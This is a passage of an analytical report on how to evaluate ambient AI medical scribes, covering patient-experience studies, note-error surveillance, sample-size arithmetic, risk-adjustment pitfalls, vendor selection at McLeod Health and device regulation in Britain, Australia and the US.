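Larger studies use the surveys that hospitals already send to patients. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied 14 emergency departments in one US health system, where clinicians decided note by note whether to use a scribe. After adjustment for age, urgency, means of arrival and where the patient went next, 82.0% of patients gave the top rating for "Doctors took the time to listen" when the clinician used a scribe, compared with 76.6% when the clinician did not. The share who gave the top rating for recommending the clinician was 77.6% with a scribe and 75.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

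The gap in listening scores was almost the same when the researchers compared each clinician's visits with and without the scribe, so it can't be explained by better listeners adopting the tool. But clinicians may have switched the scribe on for patients who could describe their problems clearly, and those patients may also have found it easier to feel heard.

Kashiouris and colleagues also found higher scores after longer recordings and treat this as support for an effect of the scribe. This support is weak because patients probably like longer conversations with or without a scribe. The survey answers cover only about 3% of encounters. The paper also reports 26,583 AI-assisted notes but 42,610 encounters with at least one such note, which is impossible unless the two figures use different definitions. It is therefore unclear which patients counted as having had a scribe.

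The pilot at Hawaii Pacific Health found no clear change in how patients rated clinicians' listening. Harvey and colleagues report that the share of patients who said the clinician had definitely listened carefully went from 92.6% to 93.2% for clinicians who used the scribe heavily. But participating clinicians' ratings of their own ability to give patients undivided attention rose from 3.5 to 4.1 out of 5. Either patients did not notice the improvement that clinicians felt, or the question could not measure it. Ekstrom cites research in which clinicians and patients often disagreed about how well they had communicated.

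Ekstrom also describes a 2026 study by Davis and colleagues at the University of Rochester, which followed 49 clinicians in nine departments. Patients' scores improved slightly after the clinicians started using a scribe. The study had no comparison group, and it used each clinician's average score, so it can't show whether the patients whose visits were recorded were the ones who gave higher scores.

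### Why one satisfaction question is weak evidence

Answers to a question such as "Would you recommend this clinic?" depend on much more than the conversation. A patient may answer no because of the waiting time or because the doctor refused antibiotics. If a scribe makes the doctor listen better but explain less, the two changes can also cancel out in a single overall score.

When patient survey scores are already high, a scribe can improve them only slightly. In Hawaii, 92.6% of patients had already given the best answer, so a scribe could add at most 7.4 percentage points. Harvey and colleagues observed a rise so small that confirming it would take about 29,000 surveys in each period, and they had about 3,000.

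Validated communication scales consist of several specific questions that researchers have tested together. The Communication Assessment Tool has 14 items about one clinician's communication in one visit. The communication questions in the Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (CAHPS), a standard US survey, include whether the clinician explained things clearly, listened carefully and showed respect. CAHPS is better for comparing organisations, and the Communication Assessment Tool is better for giving feedback to individual clinicians.

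Asking more questions also reduces the effect of chance. Suppose 30% of the variation in answers to one question reflects real differences in communication, and the rest comes from mood, wording and luck. The average of k equally good questions, each with reliability r (here 0.3), has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With 14 questions, that is 4.2 ÷ 4.9, so about 86% of the variation in the average reflects real differences.

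*Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) found no clear difference in patient experience. The study observed 535 consultations by 12 Dutch GPs, over two days without a scribe and two days with one. With the scribe, the communication score on the Patient Experience Questionnaire was 0.11 points higher on a five-point scale (95% interval −0.09 to 0.33), and the other four scores barely changed.

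The GPs offered a likely explanation. Almost all said they hardly typed during consultations anyway, so the scribe had little typing to replace. A scribe may help patients more where the doctor used to face a screen, so an evaluation should record how much clinicians typed beforehand. The interviews also revealed a possible harm that satisfaction scores would miss. One GP had become less likely to make small talk because chatting made the software's summaries less accurate.

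Ekstrom suggests that any clinic with an existing patient survey could add one CAHPS communication question and compare scores before and after adopting the scribe. A stronger design would use a full scale at every visit while clinics adopt the scribe at different times.

### What patients understand and what they leave unsaid

Patients who felt heard may still misunderstand the plan, and researchers have gathered only opinions about how well patients understand. Olson and colleagues asked clinicians how understandable their notes were for patients. In the Dutch interviews, most patients thought a scribe could give GPs more time to explain, but many had noticed no difference in their own visit. Kashiouris and colleagues had survey answers on whether doctors explained things clearly, but did not analyse them because their hypothesis concerned listening.

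Evaluators could test patients' understanding directly and cheaply by phoning them the day after the visit to ask what the doctor thinks is wrong, which medicines have changed and what should happen next. Someone who doesn't know which visits had a scribe would then compare the answers with what the clinician had intended. The caller should also ask whether the patient has read the note or letter, because a clear conversation and a wrong letter can leave a patient more confused than either would alone.

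Disclosure is harder to study because neither the recording nor the note shows what a patient held back. In a survey by Leiserowitz and colleagues (2025), some patients said they expected to withhold sensitive information from a listening device. But these were predictions, and some who expect to hold back will talk freely once they are with a doctor they trust.

The Dutch interviews weakly suggest the opposite. Most GPs and patients expected a scribe to be a barrier for someone with a problem such as addiction, domestic violence or mental illness, but most patients said they had not felt inhibited themselves. A few interviewees said the software might make psychological problems slightly harder to raise. The 48 people interviewed were mostly well educated and from a Western background, and a person with a secret is less likely to agree to a recorded interview about it.

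The University of Edinburgh review summarised by Medical Economics names substance use, domestic violence and mental health as subjects patients may avoid when a scribe is recording, and suggests that clinicians offer to switch it off. Its analysis of risks relies largely on editorials. It also found that health services mostly improvise how they ask for consent. Fewer than 10% of patients in the UCLA trial declined the scribe, but consent rates don't measure what patients leave out after agreeing to be recorded.

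Researchers could measure withholding by asking patients about sensitive matters before the visit, in a confidential questionnaire that the doctor doesn't see. Suppose 100 patients in each group report heavy drinking on the questionnaire. If 60 of those not offered a scribe mention it to the doctor, but only 50 of those offered one do, the offer has reduced disclosure by 10 percentage points. Researchers would have to ask patients after the visit whether the subject came up, because they can't record the comparison group when recording is what they are testing. They should also keep patients who declined the scribe in the group that was offered it, since patients with more to hide may be more likely to decline.

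### Prescriptions, delays and admissions

Studies have found many medication errors in draft notes, but few of these errors lead to a patient taking the wrong drug, because the clinician may correct the draft and, in many clinics, the doctor enters the prescription separately. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, clinicians describe a draft in which the software wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient described their cancer history. The cardiologist had given no such advice, and the team caught the error.

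An evaluator can follow each medicine change from the recording to the draft, the signed note and the prescription, then phone the patient a week later to check what they are taking. Out of 150 changes, for example, the evaluator might find 9 wrong in the drafts, 4 in the signed notes, 2 in the prescriptions and 1 in what the patient takes. Repeating these steps for visits without a scribe would show whether errors are less common with ordinary notes.

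Timely care has so far been measured just as indirectly. In the emergency departments studied by Kashiouris and colleagues, clinicians using a scribe finished notes 3.4 hours earlier for admitted patients and 6.0 hours earlier for those sent home, so a ward doctor or GP could read them sooner. However, the comparison of adopters with non-adopters over time did not confirm that the scribe caused the gain, and nobody measured whether treatment started earlier. The number of days from the visit to a referral, test or follow-up appointment would better reflect what patients need.

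In these departments, patients died in 229 of 216,370 encounters without a scribe (0.11%) and 20 of 42,610 encounters with one (0.05%). Kashiouris and colleagues list these deaths as a background difference between the groups, not as a result. Treating them as a result could wrongly suggest that scribes halve deaths, because clinicians rarely record a conversation during a resuscitation, and patients in the most urgent category made up 1.9% of encounters without a scribe and 1.0% of those with one.

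### How many visits it takes to detect a rare harm

A trial that compares visits with and without a scribe needs enough visits to distinguish a small increase in harm from chance. For example, if 1.0% of visits normally lead to some harm, such as an avoidable return to hospital, and a scribe raises the rate to 1.2%, two more patients would be harmed in every 1,000 visits.

The usual calculation has three ingredients.

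- The difference to detect is 0.012 − 0.010 = 0.002.
- Chance variation for an event with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 for the first rate and 0.011856 for the second, or 0.021756 together.
- A multiplier sets how sure the researchers want to be. A 5% significance level contributes 1.96 and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect contributes 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

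The number of visits needed in each group is the multiplier times the variation, divided by the square of the difference (7.85 × 0.021756 ÷ 0.002²), or about 42,700. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of visits because the difference is squared.

This figure holds only if every visit is independent of the others, but visits to the same clinician resemble each other. A careful doctor has fewer harmed patients with or without software, so 200 of that doctor's visits provide less information than 200 visits to 200 doctors. The intra-cluster correlation measures this resemblance, with 0 meaning none. If it is 0.01 and each clinician contributes 200 visits, the trial needs 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.01 = 2.99 times as many visits, or about 127,600 in each group, from about 640 clinicians. The UCLA trial had 238 physicians across all three groups.

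Collecting more visits from each clinician helps only up to a point, because even with unlimited visits the trial would need at least 427 clinicians in each group (42,700 × 0.01). The correlation of 0.01 is a guess until someone measures it. If it were 0.001, about 51,200 visits in each group would be enough.

The calculation also assumes that clinicians use the scribe in every visit. If they use it in 30% of visits, as at UCLA, and only those visits carry the extra risk, the average rate rises from 1.00% to 1.06%. The trial would then need about 445,000 visits in each group before adjusting for clustering.

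Detecting an increase in more common events takes far fewer visits. The rates in this table are illustrative, and each row assumes that the scribe raises the rate by a fifth.

| Event | Usual rate | Visits per group if independent | Visits per group at 200 per clinician | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient can't state the plan correctly | 20% | 1,700 | 5,000 | 25 |
| Patient takes a medicine wrongly | 5% | 8,200 | 24,400 | 122 |
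| Avoidable return to hospital | 1% | 42,700 | 127,600 | 638 |
| Serious injury | 0.01% | 4.3 million | 12.9 million | 64,500 |

Researchers measure eye contact and satisfaction as substitutes for later health outcomes. These would be good substitutes if scribes affected health only by changing them, but scribes also affect patients through the note. A doctor who looks up from the keyboard may hear about a symptom they would otherwise have missed, but the scribe's draft may omit an allergy, and the patient may be harmed a month later as a result. A survey asking how well the doctor listened would pick up the benefit but miss the harm.

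Something similar may have happened in the Dutch study. Patients' experience did not change, but the notes GPs made with the scribe contained about 20% fewer examination findings and measurements, such as pulse and temperature, even though GPs could add what the software had missed. An evaluation that can't count injuries should therefore measure both the conversation and the errors that reach the patient, such as wrong medicines.

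### When patients look sicker on paper

Hospitals usually adjust outcomes for how ill their patients were, so that a hospital treating frail people doesn't look dangerous. A statistical model uses recorded diagnoses to predict how many patients will have an outcome such as admission. Analysts then divide the actual number by the predicted number, and a ratio below 1 looks like good care.

A scribe can lower this ratio without helping patients, because it tends to lengthen the list of recorded diagnoses, as it did at Texas Oncology. In the Wisconsin trial, clinicians complied better with diagnosis coding rules, according to Wolfe and Welsh. The patients were no sicker, but a model based on their records would predict more bad outcomes.

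Suppose a clinic's 10,000 patients had 100 admissions in the year before it adopted a scribe, exactly as the model predicted.

| | Before the scribe | After, same care | After, worse care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual admissions | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Expected, from current diagnoses | 100 | 125 | 125 |
| Ratio | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Expected, from diagnoses before the scribe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

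If each patient's risk is calculated from current diagnoses, the clinic appears to have cut hospital admissions by 20% when admissions haven't changed, and by 12% when ten more people have been admitted. Using each patient's risk from before the clinic adopted the tool removes this error.

To adjust hospital admissions for how ill patients already were, analysts can use diagnoses from the year before the rollout, for patients of both adopters and non-adopters, along with age and earlier admissions. This works less well for new patients, who have no earlier records, and it misses people who became ill later. Evaluators should therefore publish the unadjusted admissions too. In a large randomised trial, the unadjusted comparison is already fair.

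Recording more diagnoses also distorts averages among patients with a given condition. If 100 patients with recorded diabetes have an average HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) of 8.0%, and the scribe adds 25 mild cases averaging 6.8%, the average falls to about 7.8% although nobody's blood sugar has changed. Evaluators can avoid this by setting the list of patients before clinicians start using the scribe.

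The distortion can also make a scribe look worse than it is. If analysts count falls or drug side effects by searching notes, they will find more in fuller notes, even if patients had no more of them. Admissions, deaths and laboratory results are more reliable measures, because clinicians and administrators record them whether or not a scribe wrote the visit note.

### Whether relieving clinicians protects patients

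Supporters of scribes argue that less paperwork makes clinicians less exhausted and so less likely to make mistakes. Kashiouris and colleagues cite research linking heavy workload to medical errors and missed diagnoses, and Ekstrom cites a link between burnout and clinicians' self-reported errors. If the argument is right, a scribe could help patients even when its notes are no better than those written without it.

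The trials in Los Angeles and Wisconsin support the claim that AI scribes relieve exhaustion, at least among volunteers. Whether exhaustion leads to patient harm is less certain. Doctors who harm a patient may burn out as a result, or understaffing could cause both the burnout and the errors. Exhausted doctors may also judge themselves more harshly and report more mistakes than colleagues who feel well but make just as many. Research on human scribes doesn't resolve this, since a review of 20 emergency department studies, described by Wolfe and Welsh, found no data on medical errors.

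Even if burnout harms patients, the benefit from a scribe may be small. Suppose burned-out clinicians harm patients in 1.5% of visits and other clinicians do so in 1.0%, and a scribe cuts the share of clinicians who are burned out from 50% to 40%. The average rate of harm falls from 1.25% to 1.20%, or 5 fewer patients harmed per 10,000 visits. If the scribe's own uncorrected errors harmed 6 per 10,000, patients would be slightly worse off overall. A trial would need about 760,000 visits in each group to detect the benefit alone, before allowing for clustering.

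Better evidence would come from a randomised trial that measured exhaustion and errors separately, with the errors counted by reviewers rather than by the clinicians themselves. The reviewers could look for fairly common mistakes, such as a test result that nobody acted on or a prescription that clashes with the patient's other drugs. If reducing exhaustion protects patients, clinicians offered a scribe should make fewer of these mistakes than the comparison group, and their errors should fall after their exhaustion does.

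The best evidence on whether less paperwork helps clinicians make fewer mistakes would come from tasks in which nobody uses the scribe, such as reviewing test results, renewing prescriptions or answering patients' messages. The software can't add errors to these tasks or remove any by writing a better note, so if clinicians with a scribe also made fewer mistakes there, relief from paperwork would be the most plausible explanation.

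## Putting the measures together in one evaluation

Suppose a health system with 400 clinicians wants to buy an AI scribe and to know a year later whether the purchase was sound. It evaluates the scribe in four stages and decides after each whether to continue. The cheapest tests come first, because a faulty product is much easier to drop before hundreds of clinicians depend on it.

The health system has to negotiate the contract before any testing, since a vendor has little reason to grant extra rights after the sale. The contract needs to provide notice of software updates, a version number for every note, access to audio for a sample of visits, and permission to publish results under the product's name. In a letter to NHS leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England also asks for contract rights to audit a scribe and manage changes when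 the vendor updates the model.

### Four stages for 400 clinicians

| Stage | Outcomes | Who measures | Sample | Result that stops or delays the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bench test, months 1–2 | Clinically significant errors in drafts | Review panel that doesn't know which product wrote which note | 80 recorded visits, three products | More than twice as many errors as in ordinary signed notes, or a dangerous error in a staged visit |
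| 2. Pilot, months 3–5 | Errors in drafts and signed notes, time spent on review | The same panel, plus activity logs | 40 clinicians, 600 visits | Signed notes could plausibly contain over 25% more errors than ordinary ones |
| 3. Rollout in random order, months 6–12 | Note time, exhaustion, orders, billing levels, patients' understanding | Data team, outside survey team, professional coders, telephone callers | 360 clinicians in three waves | Total working time rises, or bills exceed what the recordings support |
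| 4. Surveillance, from month 6 | Errors in signed notes, effects of updates, incidents | Safety team and panel | 60 signed notes a month, 80 recordings after each update | 14 or more of the 60 notes contain a clinically significant error, or a serious incident occurs |

For the bench test, the health system records 60 ordinary visits with patients' consent and keeps the notes the doctors wrote themselves. It adds 20 acted visits with traps, such as an allergy mentioned in passing, a withdrawn plan or an implausible dose. Every product receives the same audio.

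The limit on a product's errors comes from the doctors' own notes. Suppose the panel finds 12 clinically significant errors in those 60 notes. If clinicians catch half of a scribe's errors, a product can make 24 errors in 60 drafts and leave the record no worse than before. Product A makes 18, product B makes 22 and product C makes 41, so the health system drops C. Sixty visits are too few to tell whether A is better than B, so the health system can choose between them on price or fit with the record system. But if a product omits the allergy in a staged visit, the health system has to wait for the vendor to fix the fault before adopting it, even if the product's error total is low.

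The pilot tests the assumption that clinicians catch half the errors. The health system picks 40 clinicians at random from everyone willing and tells each one which days to use product A. The panel reviews 300 visits with the scribe and 300 without it. It finds 90 errors in the drafts, 50 in the signed versions of those drafts, and 60 in the notes written without the scribe.

Clinicians removed only 44% of the errors in the scribe drafts, but the signed scribe notes still had fewer errors than the ordinary notes (50 versus 60, a ratio of 0.83). The upper end of the ratio's 95% interval is about 1.21, which is below the limit of 1.25 that the health system set in advance, so the rollout can start. If the signed scribe notes had 70 errors, the upper end would be 1.65 and the health system would delay the rollout. These intervals are somewhat too narrow because notes by the same clinician resemble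 each other.

For the rollout, the health system randomly assigns whole clinics to start in month 6, 8 or 10, with about 120 clinicians in each wave. This keeps colleagues who share patients and templates in the same group. The UCLA and Wisconsin trials found changes in exhaustion with 238 and 66 participants, so 360 clinicians should be enough to detect effects of that size, but they are far too few to detect a rise in avoidable returns to hospital.

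The panel would spend about 600 reviewer hours in the first year, if two reviewers spend ten minutes each on every note and the vendor updates the software twice. If the scribe saves 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours, as Rotenstein and colleagues estimated, 400 clinicians would together save 600 hours in under six full clinic days.

### How McLeod Health chose its scribe

McLeod Health, a nonprofit group of seven hospitals in the Carolinas, used a shorter version of this process. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, Collier and colleagues, 2026) describes how McLeod tested four vendors in spring 2024. Three physicians acted out 15 scripted visits, with hospital leaders and staff playing the patients. The scripts included difficult accents, interruptions and relatives who gave contradictory information. Each vendor had to hand over its notes immediately, without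 editing them.

A group of 25 staff from clinical, billing and other departments then ranked the vendors without knowing which one had produced which notes. A first choice earned three points, a second choice two and a third choice one. Vendor 1 got 57 points, vendor 2 got 44 and vendor 3 got 25. McLeod excluded the fourth vendor because of its price and contract terms.

Vendors 1 and 2 then demonstrated their products inside the hospitals' record system. Nearly 20 physicians saw both demonstrations, and 90% preferred vendor 2. The technical reviewers agreed, citing its voice commands, chart summaries and help with billing codes. McLeod's leaders cancelled a planned side-by-side trial and bought vendor 2's product, even though its notes had ranked lower than vendor 1's.

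That may have been the right choice, but McLeod couldn't tell from a ranking whether vendor 2's notes were slightly less readable or contained twice as many wrong doses. The team also didn't audit notes during the pilot beyond its standard processes. A limit on errors, set before the demonstrations, would have kept extra functions from outweighing a safety problem.

The pilot's results also need care because there was no comparison group and McLeod chose clinicians from the 30% who were already most efficient at documentation. McLeod analysed 23 of the 49 who joined, and those 23 saved a total of 83 hours a month on notes, or 3.6 hours each. If the other 26 saved nothing, the average across all 49 was 1.7 hours.

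McLeod's leaders had asked clinicians to use the saved time to reduce evening work and not to see more patients, but visits by established patients rose 8.5%. The extra visits account for about $2,250 of the projected gain of $2,629 a month per clinician, and higher billing levels for the other $379. Suki, apparently the chosen vendor, supplied data for the financial analysis, which the team checked against its own records. Suki later invited the lead author to join its advisory board.

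Other hospitals can copy the scripted visits, the ban on editing and the blinded notes at little cost. They would need to add a count of errors against a list of key facts and a comparison group in the pilot.

### What published frameworks demand

REDI-ADS, the checklist from the scoping review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, covers nine domains in two tiers. According to Yesil, Tier 1 calls for bench validation, technical testing and an explicit classification of errors before deployment. Tier 2 requires health systems to show safe integration into clinical work, clear patient consent and long-term safety monitoring. Stage 1 of the hypothetical plan corresponds roughly to Tier 1, and the later stages to Tier 2.

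Biro divides the evaluation into the software, the screen on which clinicians review drafts, and the organisation around them. Testing gets more expensive in that order, so Biro suggests starting with the software. But a severe weakness in any of the three can be reason enough not to adopt the tool.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of health systems and technology companies, attaches numbers to many of the measures in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*. Most of these numbers come from single studies. The limit for documentation time, for example, comes from a 2025 study by Stults and colleagues.

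| Measure | CHAI's reference value | Origin | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation time per appointment | At least 15% or 0.9 minutes less | Stults and colleagues | Time per note fell 9.5% with one product and 1.7% with the other in the UCLA trial |
| Burnout on a five-point scale | A fall of at least 0.44 | Wisconsin trial | 0.44 was that trial's average effect |
| Potentially harmful errors in drafts | Well below 3.0 per visit | Anderson and colleagues | A free product with 6.2 per note raised this average |
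| Notes with a clinically significant error | Compare with 26.3% | Anderson and colleagues | 26.3% is a share of key facts, not of notes |
| Gap in word error rate between groups | At most 0.10 under one measure and 0.15 under another | CHAI's own working limits | The gap between Black and White speakers was 0.16 in the 2020 study |
| Billing, in relative value units per week | At least 5.8% more | Holmgren and colleagues | The study couldn't tell accurate coding from upcoding |

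CHAI warns that these values are reference points, not "universal pass/fail cut points", and tells organisations to set limits from their own baseline. The warning matters because a scribe exactly as good as the one in the Wisconsin trial would miss the burnout value about half the time by chance. The value for notes with errors also compares two different quantities, the share of facts that are correct and the share of notes that contain an error. If each note covers 20 key facts, a scribe could get 95% of all facts right and still have an error in every note.

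Higher bills also count as a success in the billing value. CHAI asks hospitals to report them alongside note quality and safety, but a chart audit is needed to tell whether a bill matched the visit.

CHAI's rules about what to do after a bad result are more useful than its numbers. If a signed note contains an error that could cause moderate or severe harm, the hospital should investigate the cause. If speech recognition is much worse for one group of patients, the hospital should fix the problem and retest. CHAI also wants hospitals to keep evidence of the patient's consent, the clinician's review, and the software version and settings for each visit. Without a record of the version, an investigator can't tell whether an update caused an error.

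### Surveillance after the rollout

After each software update, the safety team in the invented health system plays the 80 bench-test recordings to the new version. The team uses a standard test account so that an individual doctor's templates don't affect the notes.

The same version of a language model can write different notes from the same recording, so the team runs the recordings through one version several times to learn how much the notes normally vary. The team does not share the recordings with the vendor, who could otherwise tune the product to them, and it replaces some of them each year.

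Suppose the old version made a clinically significant error in 15 of the 80 notes and the new one does so in 21. The update fixed 5 notes and introduced errors into 11 others. A split this uneven would arise by chance about one time in five, so the test doesn't prove that the new version is worse overall. But the panel can still read the 11 notes that got worse. If seven of them omit a drug allergy, the hospital can report that fault to the vendor the same day.

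Some updates will arrive without notice despite the contract. Replaying ten of the recordings every week is an easy way to detect them, because a sudden change in the length or layout of the notes suggests that the software has changed.

The panel can't tell from the recordings whether clinicians still check their drafts, so it also reviews 60 randomly chosen signed notes a month. In the pilot, 13% of signed scribe notes contained a clinically significant error, so the panel expects about 8 in 60. An alarm set at 14 notes with such errors would go off by chance in about 2% of months. If the true rate doubled to 26%, the alarm would have a 73% chance of going off in the first month. A rise from 13% to 16% could go unnoticed for a long time in monthly figures, so the team also looks at quarterly totals.

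This review requires audio, but CHAI wants vendors to store as little as possible. CHAI reports that some vendors delete audio immediately and others keep it for about 90 days, while transcripts may be kept from a week to indefinitely. The hospital can get the audio while storing little of it by choosing the visits at random in advance, asking those patients for separate consent, and deleting the audio after review. Clinicians shouldn't know which visits it has chosen, because they would probably check those drafts more carefully.

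Incident reports complete the surveillance, but they can't show how often errors occur. Suppose clinicians sign 200,000 scribe notes a year and 13%, or 26,000, contain a clinically significant error. If people notice the error in 5% of those notes and report 2% of the errors they notice, the hospital receives 26 reports, or one for every thousand affected notes. The physician who wrote the note usually corrects an error without reporting it, as the feedback from UCSF suggested. Later readers may not know that software drafted the note unless it is labeled, so their report of a wrong dose may not mention the scribe.

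The number of reports also rises when staff care more about safety. If a training course persuades clinicians to report twice as often, the 26 reports become 52 even though the notes are no worse. The reports are valuable for finding kinds of error that nobody thought to test, and a staged visit that tests for each new kind can be added to the fixed set.

### When a scribe counts as a medical device

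In Britain and Australia, a scribe is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. Regulators infer the purpose from the product's functions and the maker's claims. A disclaimer doesn't help if the product or its advertising contradicts it. The British rules come from *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published in July 2026. The Australian rules come from the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA).

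| What the product does | Device in Britain? | Device in Australia? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a visit for the clinician to review | No | No |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions named aloud | No | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary using the patient's record | No | No, if it doesn't decide what in the record is relevant |
| Only summarises visits, but the maker says it guides diagnosis | Yes | Yes |
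| Suggests diagnoses or treatments | Yes | Yes, though it may be exempt from registration |
| Orders tests without a clinician's approval | Yes | Yes |

The Australian condition on discharge summaries could matter a great deal, because a program that condenses years of records has to leave some information out.

In Britain, makers of devices in class IIa or above need certification from an outside body. For scribes that are not devices, the buyer bears most of the responsibility. NHS England expects hospital boards to ensure that clinicians review the output, that staff know how to report incidents, and that someone checks whether a new function has turned the product into a device. Bird & Bird's legal commentary, *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, explains that suppliers generally need device registration to join the NHS's supplier registry, and that device makers must report serious incidents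 to the MHRA.

These rules may change soon. In September 2026, the MHRA published an independent commission's recommendations (*National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026). The recommendations support regulating a product throughout its life. The government accepted all 44 in October, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026).

According to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026), Australia's TGA reviewed the 12 most widely used scribes and concluded that eight probably had medical device functions and two probably were not devices. It needed more information about the other two. Devices must be on the national register unless they are exempt. If an update adds a medical function, the maker must either stop supplying the product until it is registered, remove the function or qualify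 for the exemption. In August, a TGA official announced compliance action against makers that had skipped approval, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026).

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes administrative support software from the definition of a device. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the basis for the advice themselves. A scribe that only drafts notes for review therefore generally reaches the market without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to Biro, the field has no established testing standards, and hospitals rely on vendors' results or their own. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026) reports that the FDA and its UK counterpart, the MHRA, were still working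 on rules better suited to generative AI in October.

### Should vendors have to prove safety before they sell?

Without a legal requirement, vendors have little reason to publish safety data, and the British rules may discourage research on how these tools affect patients. Under the MHRA's guidance, a tool that only summarises becomes a medical device if its maker claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A vendor that ran a trial and advertised a good result could therefore bring its product under device law, while a competitor that ran no trial would stay outside it.

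Britain's Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that regulators may treat similar products differently because they are marketed differently. It also worries that responsibility will fall on individual clinicians and hospitals. Few hospitals can do the testing that the hypothetical health system does, so if a rule leaves testing to buyers, many won't test.

The British technology trade body techUK welcomed the clarity of the MHRA's guidance in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026). Australian vendors also asked for clarity, as long as regulators didn't stifle innovation, according to The Medical Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review*.

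Two arguments against compulsory trials are stronger than the cost to vendors. A year-long trial would lead to approval of a version of the software that the vendor has since replaced. It would also delay a tool that relieves exhausted clinicians, who make mistakes too. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro think regulation may need to change, but they don't claim that current scribes are demonstrably unsafe. They suggest surveillance after sale, mandatory incident reports and new evaluations when the model changes.

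These objections are strong against requiring proof of patient benefit before sale, since that proof could only come from a product already in wide use, but they are weak against requiring a bench test. An independent laboratory could run every product on the same secret recordings, publish the errors by type and severity, and repeat the test after each major update. In the invented plan, testing three products took 100 reviewer hours. The test wouldn't show how well clinicians check drafts, but it would catch a product like C before it was used with patients.

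### What a small clinic can do

A clinic with ten clinicians can't run a randomised rollout, but it can act out a few scripted visits, including one with an allergy mentioned in passing, and check the notes against the scripts. This takes an afternoon and would expose the worst products. The check is especially worthwhile for free products, which Cresswell and colleagues say vendors market directly to clinicians to build support before a purchase.

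After that, each clinician could swap one recorded visit a month with a colleague, who compares the signed note with the audio. That gives 120 checked notes a year. The clinic can also log evening work, ask clinicians who stop using the scribe why they stopped, and keep a shared list of errors. If staff copy notes into the record by hand, someone should check that each note is in the right patient's chart.

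Measuring error rates for separate patient groups, effects on diagnoses and rare injuries takes far more visits than one clinic has. If fifty clinics each sent ten checked notes a month to a shared centre, it would receive 500 a month, about eight times as many as the 400-clinician system reviews. The clinics would need to use the same severity scale and review instruction, or the centre would mostly be measuring differences between reviewers. The pooled results would help a clinic choose a scribe only if the centre named the products, which vendors' contracts would have to allow.
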